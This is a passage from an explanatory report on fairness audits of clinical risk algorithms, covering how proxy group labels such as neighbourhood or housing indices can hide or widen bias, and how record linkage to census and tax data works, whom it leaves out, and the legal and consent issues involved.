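In the first example on audits, the algorithm's errors depended only on income. To close the small gap that the audit found between neighbourhoods, a developer could flag 75 of the 540 patients in the poorest fifth whom the algorithm had missed. If the developer chose them at random, the rates would change as follows:

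| True positive rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth of neighbourhoods | 73% | 76.75% |
| Other neighbourhoods | 76.75% | 76.75% |
| Low income | 60% | 61.9% |
| Not low income | 80% | 80.5% |

The gap between neighbourhoods disappears, but the gap between income groups falls only from 20 points to 18.5. Nearly half of the extra flags go to patients who do not have low incomes, and none go to the 520 low-income patients whom the algorithm missed in other neighbourhoods.

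The correction can also widen the income gap. In the example where the gap reversed, the algorithm did 6 points better in the poorest neighbourhoods but 22 points worse for people with low incomes. If a developer removed flags at random in the poorest neighbourhoods until the two rates matched, about 41 low-income patients would lose their flags and the income gap would grow to 23 points. Adding flags in the other neighbourhoods would instead reduce the income gap to about 18 points, but a neighbourhood audit would show no gap after either correction.

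Sometimes a proxy doesn't reveal a model's errors, so the developer finds nothing to correct. The model at the start of this section was already calibrated in both kinds of neighbourhood, so recalibrating it by neighbourhood would change nothing, and it would still predict half the real risk for most people with low incomes.

### Limits on the error

In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) worked out how unfair a model can be to the real groups after a developer has made it fair to the proxy groups. If a real group and its proxy are the same size, the rate for the real group can miss its target by at most the share of its members that the proxy puts in the wrong group.

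This is because the two groups overlap. In the running example, 35% of the people with low incomes are also in the proxy group, and the model treats them the same way whichever group they are counted in. It could treat the other 65% in any way, so in the worst case the true positive rate for people with low incomes would be 65 points from the target. The real error is usually much smaller, but a neighbourhood label does not guarantee that.

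Wang and colleagues propose two ways to train a model that is fair to the real groups. The first requires the model to be fair to every possible group that differs from the proxy group by no more than a set amount. When the proxy puts 65% of people in the wrong group, so many groups would qualify that the model would probably have to treat nearly everyone alike. The second narrows the possible groups by using a small sample in which both the real group and the proxy are known. In two case studies, these methods came closer to fairness for the real groups than treating the proxy groups as the real ones.

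Under some conditions, a correction based on a proxy is at least safe. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied a common method that adjusts a model's decisions until both true positive and false positive rates match across groups. They proved that using faulty group labels to work out the adjustment will not increase the real gap if two conditions hold:

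- The shares of the two groups whom the labels misplace add up to no more than 100%.
- Among people with the same real group and the same outcome, the model's predictions are unrelated to whether the label is wrong.

The neighbourhood label meets the first condition in the running example, since 65% and 16.25% add up to 81.25%. It fails the second whenever the model uses the neighbourhood as an input, because the model then treats low-income people in poor areas differently from low-income people elsewhere. If either condition fails, the correction can widen the gap, and Awasthi and colleagues advise against using it.

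The proof also assumes that each patient's real group is known when the model is used, even if the group labels in the training data were wrong. A hospital would meet this assumption if it developed the correction with neighbourhood data and then asked each new patient about income, but most health systems that rely on neighbourhood proxies do not ask.

According to *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors (2022)*, a developer without any data on the real groups can reduce the largest gap consistent with the available data, but cannot be sure that the real gap will shrink. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness (2021)* describes proxies designed so that a model that is fair to the proxy groups is also fair to the real ones. Building such a proxy requires data on the real groups for at least some people. The paper's proof that a perfect proxy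 exists also assumes that a person's group makes no difference to the outcome once the model's other inputs are known. That assumption would be false in the running example, where income affects the risk of admission and the model has no other information about income.

### Dementia models in Minnesota

Liu and colleagues corrected the same dementia models using different proxies. They trained four types of model on age, sex and five years of diagnoses to predict who would develop dementia in the following year. Their smaller dataset covered 3,041 people in Olmsted County, Minnesota, of whom 679 developed dementia. The larger one covered 19,572 people from the same county.

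They used three measures of socioeconomic status. Two were versions of the Area Deprivation Index, one ranking areas across the country and the other within Minnesota. The third, available only for the smaller dataset, was HOUSES, a housing-based index. *Rural–urban health disparities for mood disorders and obesity in a midwestern community* (Patten, Juhn and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the sum of standardised scores for a home's bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and estimated value, taken from local property records.

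Its developers call HOUSES an individual measure, and it does distinguish between neighbours in different homes. But it describes the home, so it is still a proxy for the person. A widow with a small pension who had stayed in the large family house would score high, and so would a student renting a room there.

The three measures often classified different people as disadvantaged. Of the 652 people with low status by the housing index, 78 (12%) also had low status by the national deprivation index, and 261 (40%) by the state deprivation index.

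The 12% overlap overstates the disagreement. Only 129 people in the dataset had low status by the national index, so the overlap could not have been higher than 20%. If the two measures were unrelated, about 28 people would have been low on both, but 78 were, nearly three times as many. With the state index, 261 people were low on both measures, about 1.6 times as many as expected by chance.

Liu and colleagues corrected the models by adding synthetic low-status patients, made by blending the records of similar real ones, to balance the training data. They repeated the correction for each measure. The table shows the results for one type of model, a random forest, in the smaller dataset. Each figure is the difference in balanced error rate between the low- and high-status groups, as a percentage of the high-status group's rate. A negative figure means the model's balanced error rate was lower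 for the low-status group.

| Measure used to balance the training data | Gap by national index | Gap by state index | Gap by housing index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 30.3% | 8.1% |
| National deprivation index | −5.8% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| State deprivation index | −30.4% | 3.9% | −2.0% |
| Housing index | 25.1% | 15.9% | 2.2% |

Balancing on a measure always reduced the gap on that measure, in all four types of model and both datasets. It usually reduced the gap on the other measures too, but in 7 of 32 cases that gap grew. For example, balancing on the housing index tripled the random forest's gap on the national index.

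In that result, the gap rose from 8.38% to either 30.37%, according to the paper's text, or 25.13%, according to its table. The table has −30.37% for balancing on the state index, so the figure in the text may come from the wrong row, with the minus sign dropped.

A more serious problem is that the group classed as low-status by the national index was small. The researchers kept 30% of the data for testing, which would leave about 39 people from this group, roughly 10 of whom developed dementia. One more missed case would raise the group's balanced error rate by about 5 percentage points. For men in the group, the random forest's error rate was 54%, with an uncertainty range of 17% to 88%. The group was also small in the training data, where the researchers had to create nearly 2,000 synthetic patients from about 90 real ones.

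The significance tests also need checking. In the original models, the random forest's error rate was 31.8% for people with low status by the housing index and 29.4% for everyone else. The uncertainty ranges, 24% to 39% and 25% to 34%, overlap heavily, yet the paper reports a significant difference. The researchers estimated these ranges by resampling the same test patients 1,000 times, and appear to have treated the 1,000 results as independent observations. If so, almost any difference would look significant, because resampling does not add new patients. The researchers did not test whether the reductions in the gaps were significant, and present them as descriptive evidence.

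The gaps were smaller in the larger dataset, which gives more reliable estimates. Before any correction, the error rate was 5% to 9% higher for people with low status by the national index, depending on the type of model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the housing index may be better than area measures for correcting models. In the smaller dataset, balancing on it improved three of the four models for both high- and low-status groups, whereas most other corrections slightly reduced overall performance. But the study had no data on people's incomes or education, so it cannot show which measure identified disadvantaged people most accurately, or whether any of the corrections helped them. Nearly everyone in both datasets was White, so the results may not apply to more diverse populations.

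### When the records are incomplete

An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests why balancing the training data may not be enough. In 2022, Juhn and colleagues used the housing index to check models that predicted asthma attacks in children. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* reports that the balanced error rate for children in the lowest quarter of the index was 1.35 times the rate for the other children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the children in the lowest quarter and 24% of the others.

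Synthetic patients cannot fill that gap. If a poor child's asthma attacks are missing from the record, a synthetic child based on that record will not have them either. The training data would include more low-status patients but no new information about their asthma.

Low-status patients do not always get worse predictions. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* describes models of childhood obesity that performed slightly better for African American patients and patients on Medicaid than for patients overall. A developer who assumed the models were worse for these groups and adjusted the models in advance could have created a gap, or widened one that already favoured these groups.

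## Linking records person by person

The Minnesota researchers could not check whether their corrections helped people with low incomes, because their data did not include anyone's income. Data linkage can sometimes supply it by joining a patient's hospital record to the same person's tax return or census answers. An analyst can then audit the algorithm using each person's recorded income instead of an estimate based on their neighbourhood. However, linkage fails to match people in some groups more often than others, and statistical agencies are generally not allowed to send the linked records back to a clinic.

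### Exact matching

The simplest method, exact (or deterministic) matching, joins two records if they share an identifier such as a health card number. It works well for files from the same provincial health plan. Census and tax files do not include health card numbers, so analysts compare names, birth dates, sex and addresses.

Small differences in these fields can cause an exact rule to miss a match. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a woman who appears as "Steele" in one file and "Steel" in another. An exact rule would treat her as two people. Nicknames and hyphens cause the same problem.

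Linkage can produce a **missed match**, in which the analyst fails to join two records of the same person, or a **false match**, in which the analyst joins records of two different people. According to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, exact matching is prone to missed matches but makes few false ones, because two people are unlikely to share a full set of identifiers by chance.

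### Adding up the evidence

Probabilistic matching gives each pair of records a score that depends on which fields agree. Two probabilities determine how much a field counts. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move and clerks make typing errors. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. *Privacy preserving linkage using multiple match-keys* gives the two formulas, which analysts usually calculate with base-2 logarithms:

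points if the field agrees = log₂(*m* / *u*)

points if the field differs = log₂((1 − *m*) / (1 − *u*))

*Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2017) gives *m* and *u* values for the hospital records of children and young adults in England. The table applies them to two records from different hospitals. One record lacks an NHS number, the English equivalent of a health card number, so this field adds nothing to the match score.

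| Field | *m* | *u* | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.90 | 0.5 | Agrees | +0.85 |
| Day of birth | 0.95 | 0.032 | Agrees | +4.88 |
| Month of birth | 0.94 | 0.083 | Agrees | +3.50 |
| Year of birth | 0.91 | 0.05 | Agrees | +4.19 |
| Postcode | 0.68 | 0.00001 | Agrees | +16.05 |
| Hospital's own patient number | 0.62 | 0.00002 | Differs | −1.40 |
| NHS number | 0.90 | 0.00001 | Missing | 0 |
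| Total | | | | 28.07 |

Matching on sex adds less than one point because half of all unrelated pairs agree on it. Matching on postcode adds 16 because two unrelated patients almost never share one.

Each point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person, so 28.07 points multiply the odds by about 280 million. The final probability also depends on the number of records in the files. If each file covered the same million children, a random pair would have a one in a million chance of being a match. After the comparison, the odds of a match would be about 280 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

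Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found 3,642 records with this pattern that the existing exact rules had not linked. The pattern scores 24.7 points in their table, less than their published values imply, but both totals are above their cut-off of 21.5.

If the child had moved house between the two hospital stays, the postcode would subtract 1.64 points instead of adding 16.05. The total would fall to 10.4 and the probability of a match to about 0.1%, even though the records belong to the same child.

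Twins cause the opposite problem, a false match. Twin sisters with the same birthday and address would also score 28 points, because the method treats each field as independent evidence. *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, which compared patient records from two Los Angeles health systems, reported false matches between twins and between people with similar, common names who shared a birthday.

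### Where to set the cut-off

The analyst has to decide how many points a pair of records needs to count as a match. Lowering the cut-off finds more true matches but also accepts more false ones. Sayers and colleagues describe a compromise with two cut-offs, where a clerk reviews the pairs that score between them.

Hagger-Johnson and colleagues tried three cut-offs and checked the results against a more detailed linkage that also used diagnoses and family doctors.

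| Cut-off | False matches, 1998–2003 | Missed matches, 1998–2003 | False matches, 2010–2015 | Missed matches, 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed (10) | 3.7% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Middle (21.5) | 3.6% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Strict (30) | 2.5% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The strict cut-off would have rejected the first pair in the example. It nearly tripled missed matches in the older records but made little difference in the newer ones. Nearly half of the older records lacked an NHS number, compared with about 1% of the newer ones, so better data reduced missed matches more than any choice of cut-off did.

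In a fairness audit, a false match gives a patient somebody else's income. If this happened at random to 2% of patients, the audit would still detect 98% of the true gap, so the 20-point gap from the earlier example would appear as 19.6 points, compared with 3.75 points using the neighbourhood label. A missed match is often more serious because it removes the patient from the audit.

### Keeping names apart from health records

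Linking records requires names and addresses, but studying the linked data usually does not. Agencies therefore split the work so that the people who study the health records never see who the patients are.

Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, describe how the US Census Bureau does this:

1. A health organisation sends its records to the Bureau's secure computers.
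2. A program compares each patient's Social Security number, name, birth date, sex and address with a reference file. It tries an exact match first and then a probabilistic one.
3. If it finds a match, it gives the record an anonymous key, which is the same for that person in all of the Bureau's population files.
4. The Bureau removes the Social Security number, name and address.
5. Researchers use the key to join the health record to the person's census answers.

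Statistics Canada has a similar system, which stores names and birth dates separately from the data that researchers analyse.

Organisations that are not allowed to share names can compare codes instead. Each one runs its patients' details through the same secret formula, which turns them into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. A single typing error usually produces a completely different code, so they may create several codes for each patient from different combinations of fields.

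A record can identify someone even after the name is removed, because only one person in the country may have a particular combination of age, occupation, neighbourhood and rare disease. Agencies therefore keep linked data in secure facilities and check tables before researchers can take them out.

### American linkages

*Linking Electronic Health Records to the American Community Survey* (2022) tested the Census Bureau's system on about 200,000 patients of a health system in the southeastern United States. The patients were aged 25 to 74 and had made at least two visits between 2016 and 2019. The Bureau found keys for 94% of them. Of those, only 15.5% had taken part in the American Community Survey between 2001 and 2017, which left about 29,000 with linked survey answers.

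The survey covers income, education and work, but it reaches only a small share of households each year. Some answers were also given more than 15 years before the hospital visits, so a patient who was a student when surveyed might have become a well-paid engineer by the time of the visit.

Linkage works much better for race, because the main US census asks everyone about it. Ouyang and colleagues linked records from a national registry of primary care practices to three censuses and 18 years of the survey. They obtained keys for 97.7% of eligible patients, and 93.9% of those, or 5.86 million people, had usable race data in at least one census source.

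The health records had no race or ethnicity for 19.3% of these patients. For another 8.0%, or about one in ten of those with an answer in both sources, the health record and the census disagreed. Disagreement was least common for White, Black and Asian patients and most common for patients who were American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, or multiracial.

These differences affected estimates for all 50 health outcomes in the study. For example, the estimated rate of type 2 diabetes among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients changed by 24%.

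Linkage can also fill gaps in insurance records. About 19% of people enrolled in Medicaid had no recorded race or ethnicity, and linking their records to census and survey data cut the number with missing race by nearly 63%, according to TechTarget's *US Census Bureau Data Linkage Bridges Gaps in Race Data Collection*. That would leave about 7% of enrollees with no recorded race.

### Canadian linkages

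In Canada, income is easier to link than race. Statistics Canada has taken incomes for the census from tax records since 2016, so it has them for most people. But it asks about race only on the long-form census, which goes to about a quarter of households. The 2021 short form had questions about everyone's sex at birth and gender, but one person often answers for the whole household and may not know, or report, another member's gender.

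Statistics Canada has linked several rounds of the long-form census to tax, hospital, cancer and death records. The studies by Riley and colleagues and by Davis and colleagues, described earlier, depended on such links.

A newer project combines personal and neighbourhood data. *Multilevel Estimation of the Relative Impacts of Social Determinants* (Plante, Datta Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a Canadian Social Determinants Urban Laboratory, which would draw on 15 existing databases. Its core is a national health survey that Statistics Canada has already linked to hospital stays, emergency visits, cancers, deaths and 20 years of tax records. The researchers will use past postal codes to add neighbourhood measures such as air pollution and walkability.

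The project will have both a person's tax record and the income of their neighbourhood, so it could help separate the effects of personal and neighbourhood income. That would address whether area still matters among people with the same income, a question Limburg and colleagues left open.

The project is less suited to audits of small groups. The survey adds about 65,000 people a year, for an eventual total of roughly half a million. If the sample were 4.3% Black, like the population, it would include about 21,500 Black respondents, and far fewer with any one health outcome. The project also covers only cities and towns with a core population of at least 10,000, which leaves out rural areas. Its hospital data do not include Quebec.

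Another source is available in Ontario, where ICES, a research institute that holds the province's health records, has linked them to federal immigration records. The immigration records show a permanent resident's country of birth, language and immigration category, such as refugee or skilled worker. An analyst could use them to check whether an algorithm misses more illness among refugees than among other immigrants. But they do not include people born in Canada, so they cannot be used to compare Black and white patients in general.

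### Who gets left out

A linked dataset includes only patients who appear in both files. Someone who arrived in Canada after the last census has no census record. People without housing are hard for census staff to find, and the long form leaves out residents of institutions such as nursing homes.

A person's records may not link even if that person is in both files. In *Addressing Health Disparities by Integrating Electronic Health Records with Census Data*, Limburg, Motro and colleagues (2022) studied which of the 200,000 patients in the sample received a key. They estimated the chance of receiving one for five types of patient, all men born in 1985 or later who lived in the state.

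| Race | Ethnicity | Language | Insurance | Chance of a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Not Hispanic | English | Private | 99.6% |
| White | Hispanic | English | Private | 98.9% |
| Other | Hispanic | English | Private | 97.3% |
| Other | Hispanic | Spanish, needs a translator | Private | 86.6% |
| Other | Hispanic | Spanish, needs a translator | None | 35.3% |

The researchers suggest several reasons. People born abroad are less likely to have a Social Security number, and without one the program has to rely on names and addresses. Many Hispanic people have two surnames, which clerks may record in different ways. Some patients move often, and some do not want to be found.

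Leaving out patients whose records can't be linked can hide an unfair algorithm. Suppose 1,000 Hispanic patients were admitted to hospital and an analyst can link 600 of them. The algorithm had flagged 75% of the linked patients but only 50% of the other 400, perhaps because their medical records were thinner. The true positive rate is therefore 65% for the whole group, but 75% in the linked data. If the rate for non-Hispanic patients is also 75%, the audit would miss a gap of 10 percentage points.

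The analyst can give more weight to linked patients who resemble those who could not be linked, for example uninsured Spanish speakers. This helps if the algorithm treats similar patients alike whether or not they were linked, but it does not correct for differences that the hospital never recorded.

Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-based name embeddings reduce ethnic disparities in record linkage quality*, tested how spelling errors affect linkage. They added realistic errors to the names of 848,566 North Carolina voters and tried to link each altered record to the original. When every group had the same share of errors, missed matches differed only modestly between groups. In another test, they put errors in about 1% of White voters' names and in a far larger share of other groups' names. The table shows missed matches in that test for a common method, which gives rare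 names more weight, and for a new one that also compares the structure of first names.

| | Common method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| White | 15% | 18% |
| Black | 24% | 19% |
| Asian | 46% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 52% | 28% |
| Indigenous or Pacific Islander | 75% | 34% |

The new method narrowed the gaps, but it raised false matches from 0.6% to 4.3% overall. These figures come from an extreme test, in which more than two-thirds of surnames in the Indigenous and Pacific Islander group contained errors, so real gaps are probably smaller. Still, the results suggest that recording names more carefully would help more than a better formula.

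Studies of real records find smaller or unclear differences between groups. In Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, reviewers in Indiana checked 62,000 pairs of records by hand and compared their decisions with a standard algorithm's. The share of true matches that the algorithm found ranged from 70% to 97% by age, 76% to 98% by sex and 85% to 99% by ethnicity. By race, the lowest figure is 58% in the paper's results but 85% in its abstract.

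These ranges cover several datasets as well as several groups, so they do not mean that the algorithm missed 41% more matches for one race than for another. Much of the variation came from the source of the records. For Asian, Black and White patients, the algorithm did worse on newborn screening records than on records from the statewide health network. The race comparison included only pairs in which both records gave the same race, so it left out patients with missing or conflicting entries, who tend to be the hardest to match.

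Missed matches can also change the outcome that an algorithm predicts. If a hospital system fails to link a patient's second stay to the first, the patient does not count as readmitted. In the English records, the odds of readmission for patients with no fixed address were 0.58 times those for patients in less deprived areas under the detailed linkage, but 0.40 times under the existing exact rules. A readmission model trained on records linked by the exact rules would underestimate the risk for patients with no fixed address.

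### What linked data can repair

The clearest use of linkage is to audit an algorithm after it has scored patients. The analyst brings those scores into the secure facility, links the patients to their census or tax records, and calculates true positive rates by actual race or income.

Small groups are still difficult to audit because the linked data include few of their patients. Suppose a province has algorithm scores for a million patients, of whom 5% had the outcome. If a quarter of them filled in the long-form census and 94% of their records could be linked, the audit would include about 11,750 patients with the outcome, of whom about 500 would be Black. A hospital with 10,000 patients would have about 118 patients with the outcome in its audit, of whom five would be Black. Linked audits by race therefore need to cover a province or the whole country.

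Linkage can also help analysts who have only neighbourhood data. A statistical agency could link records for a sample of patients, work out how often the neighbourhood label is wrong, and publish the error rates without releasing anyone's record. Those analysts could then use the error rates in the correction formula for audits, if their own patients were similar to the sample and the formula's assumptions held.

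The linked sample has to be large. In the earlier example, the true gap was 20 points. If the predictive values came from 1,000 linked patients, chance error in those values alone could put the corrected gap between about 15 and 32 points. With 10,000 patients, the range would be about 18 to 23.

Linkage is much less useful for decisions about individual patients. A clinic cannot apply a different cut-off to low-income patients unless it knows who they are, and the agency is usually not allowed to tell it. A developer might be able to use linked data during training only, to build a model that does not need a new patient's income. The agency would still have to agree that this use was permitted and that nobody could work out personal details from the finished model.

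### What the law allows

Census agencies can require people to answer partly because they promise to use the answers only for statistics. In the United States, Title 13 of the federal code lets the Census Bureau link records, but the Bureau must keep the links confidential and use them for its own statistical work. Canada's Statistics Act forbids Statistics Canada from disclosing census answers that could identify a person, with limited exceptions such as written consent. A doctor therefore cannot look up a patient's race or income in a linked census file.

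Health privacy laws are more flexible about sharing patient records. Ouyang and colleagues did not need each patient's consent because US health privacy rules allowed the registry to send its records securely to the Census Bureau. Ontario's health privacy law lets organisations give ICES personal health information without consent so that ICES can evaluate and help plan the health system.

Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include race and health but not income, which falls under the EU's ordinary data protection rules. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit access to the data, document why it needed them, and delete them after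 correcting the bias.

The same article bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data, which could make it hard for a company to link records through an outside agency. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. It also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Developers who want to rely on the article need to check which version and start date apply.

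### Objections and replies

Privacy is the most common objection to linking records. A file that combines diagnoses, income and race would do more harm if leaked than any of its parts. Keeping names separate from the rest of the data and deleting the linked file when a project ends both reduce this risk.

Consent is harder to resolve. Patients gave their details to get treatment, and most never learn that a researcher has linked those details to their census return. The Census Bureau publishes notices about its linkages, but few patients are likely to read them. Researchers argue that asking each person would be impractical and would bias the results, because people who agree differ from those who refuse.

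Brazer and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they would let health systems automatically share their race, ethnicity and language data. The odds of being willing were about half as high among people in fair or poor health as among those in very good or excellent health. Willingness also varied with racial identity and trust in health care providers. An opt-in linkage would therefore lose many of the sickest patients. But the survey also shows that many of them object, which is a reason to offer at least a clear notice and a way to opt out.

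Surveillance worries people who have reason to fear the state. Someone with uncertain immigration status may avoid a clinic if its records might reach the immigration department. The usual reply is that linked data go only to researchers and that the law forbids using them against individuals. That protection depends on future governments keeping the law. Private companies such as Datavant and HealthVerity now link health data too (Paddock, Franco and colleagues, 2024, *Statistical Data Integration for Health Policy Evidence-Building*), and a census agency's promise to use data only for statistics does not bind them.

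Indigenous data sovereignty raises a question about collective rights that individual consent cannot settle. Linking records to the census could identify thousands of First Nations patients and produce statistics about their communities, even if those communities never agreed to the study. Stirling and colleagues treat Indigenous data sovereignty, including the OCAP principles described earlier, as a commitment separate from a general inclusion policy.

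Community governance is the main practical answer. A First Nation can negotiate an agreement before any linkage, decide which questions researchers may study, review the findings before publication and keep control of the data. Black health leaders in Ontario have proposed a similar framework called EGAP (engagement, governance, access and protection). An agreement that lets a community refuse gives it much more control than an advisory committee that can only comment.

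**Cost and delay** make linkage less useful for auditing algorithms that change often. Ouyang and colleagues used health records that ended in 2021, first accessed the linked data in September 2023 and published in March 2026. The Canadian project planned to start with data from 2011 to 2015. A hospital may have replaced an algorithm by the time an audit of it is published. Permanent linkage systems can shorten the wait because researchers do not have to match the same people again for every study, but approvals still take time.

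### Linking records or asking patients

Asking patients avoids several of these problems. Patients know they are being asked and can refuse, their answers are current, and the hospital can use those answers in care if privacy rules allow. Asking patients and linking records also miss different people.

| | Linking records | Asking patients |
|---|---|---|
| Covers past patients | Yes | Usually not |
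| Age of the information | Often several years | Current when the patient answers |
| Who is often missing | Recent arrivals, people who move often, people without housing | People who decline and people whom staff do not ask |
| Available for a patient's care | Generally not | Yes, within privacy rules |
| Same questions everywhere | Yes, within one census | Only if hospitals share a standard |

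Records can stay incomplete when staff do not follow up on unanswered questions. The health system that Limburg, Motro and colleagues studied asked about race and ethnicity only at a patient's first visit. It had no procedure for asking again if the patient didn't answer, and about 10% of patients had no recorded race. Social circumstances are recorded even less often when doing so is optional. Paddock and colleagues report that US doctors could add a code to Medicare claims to show that they had discussed matters such as income or access to food, but only 1.6% of claims in 2019 had one.

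A census answer is not always more accurate than a clinic's record, partly because people change how they describe themselves. Ouyang and colleagues cite research in which about 6% of people gave a different race or ethnicity in the 2010 US census than in 2000. Two sources may therefore disagree because a person answered honestly both times, but in different years.

Asking patients is usually the better long-term way to record race and gender, because these depend on how people describe themselves. For income, tax records have an advantage, since many patients do not know their household's exact income or would rather not tell a hospital. Linkage can also help when some patients do not answer a hospital's questions. If 80% answer a question about race, a statistical agency could link all patients to the census and report how the other 20% differ, without revealing any individual's census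 answers to the hospital.
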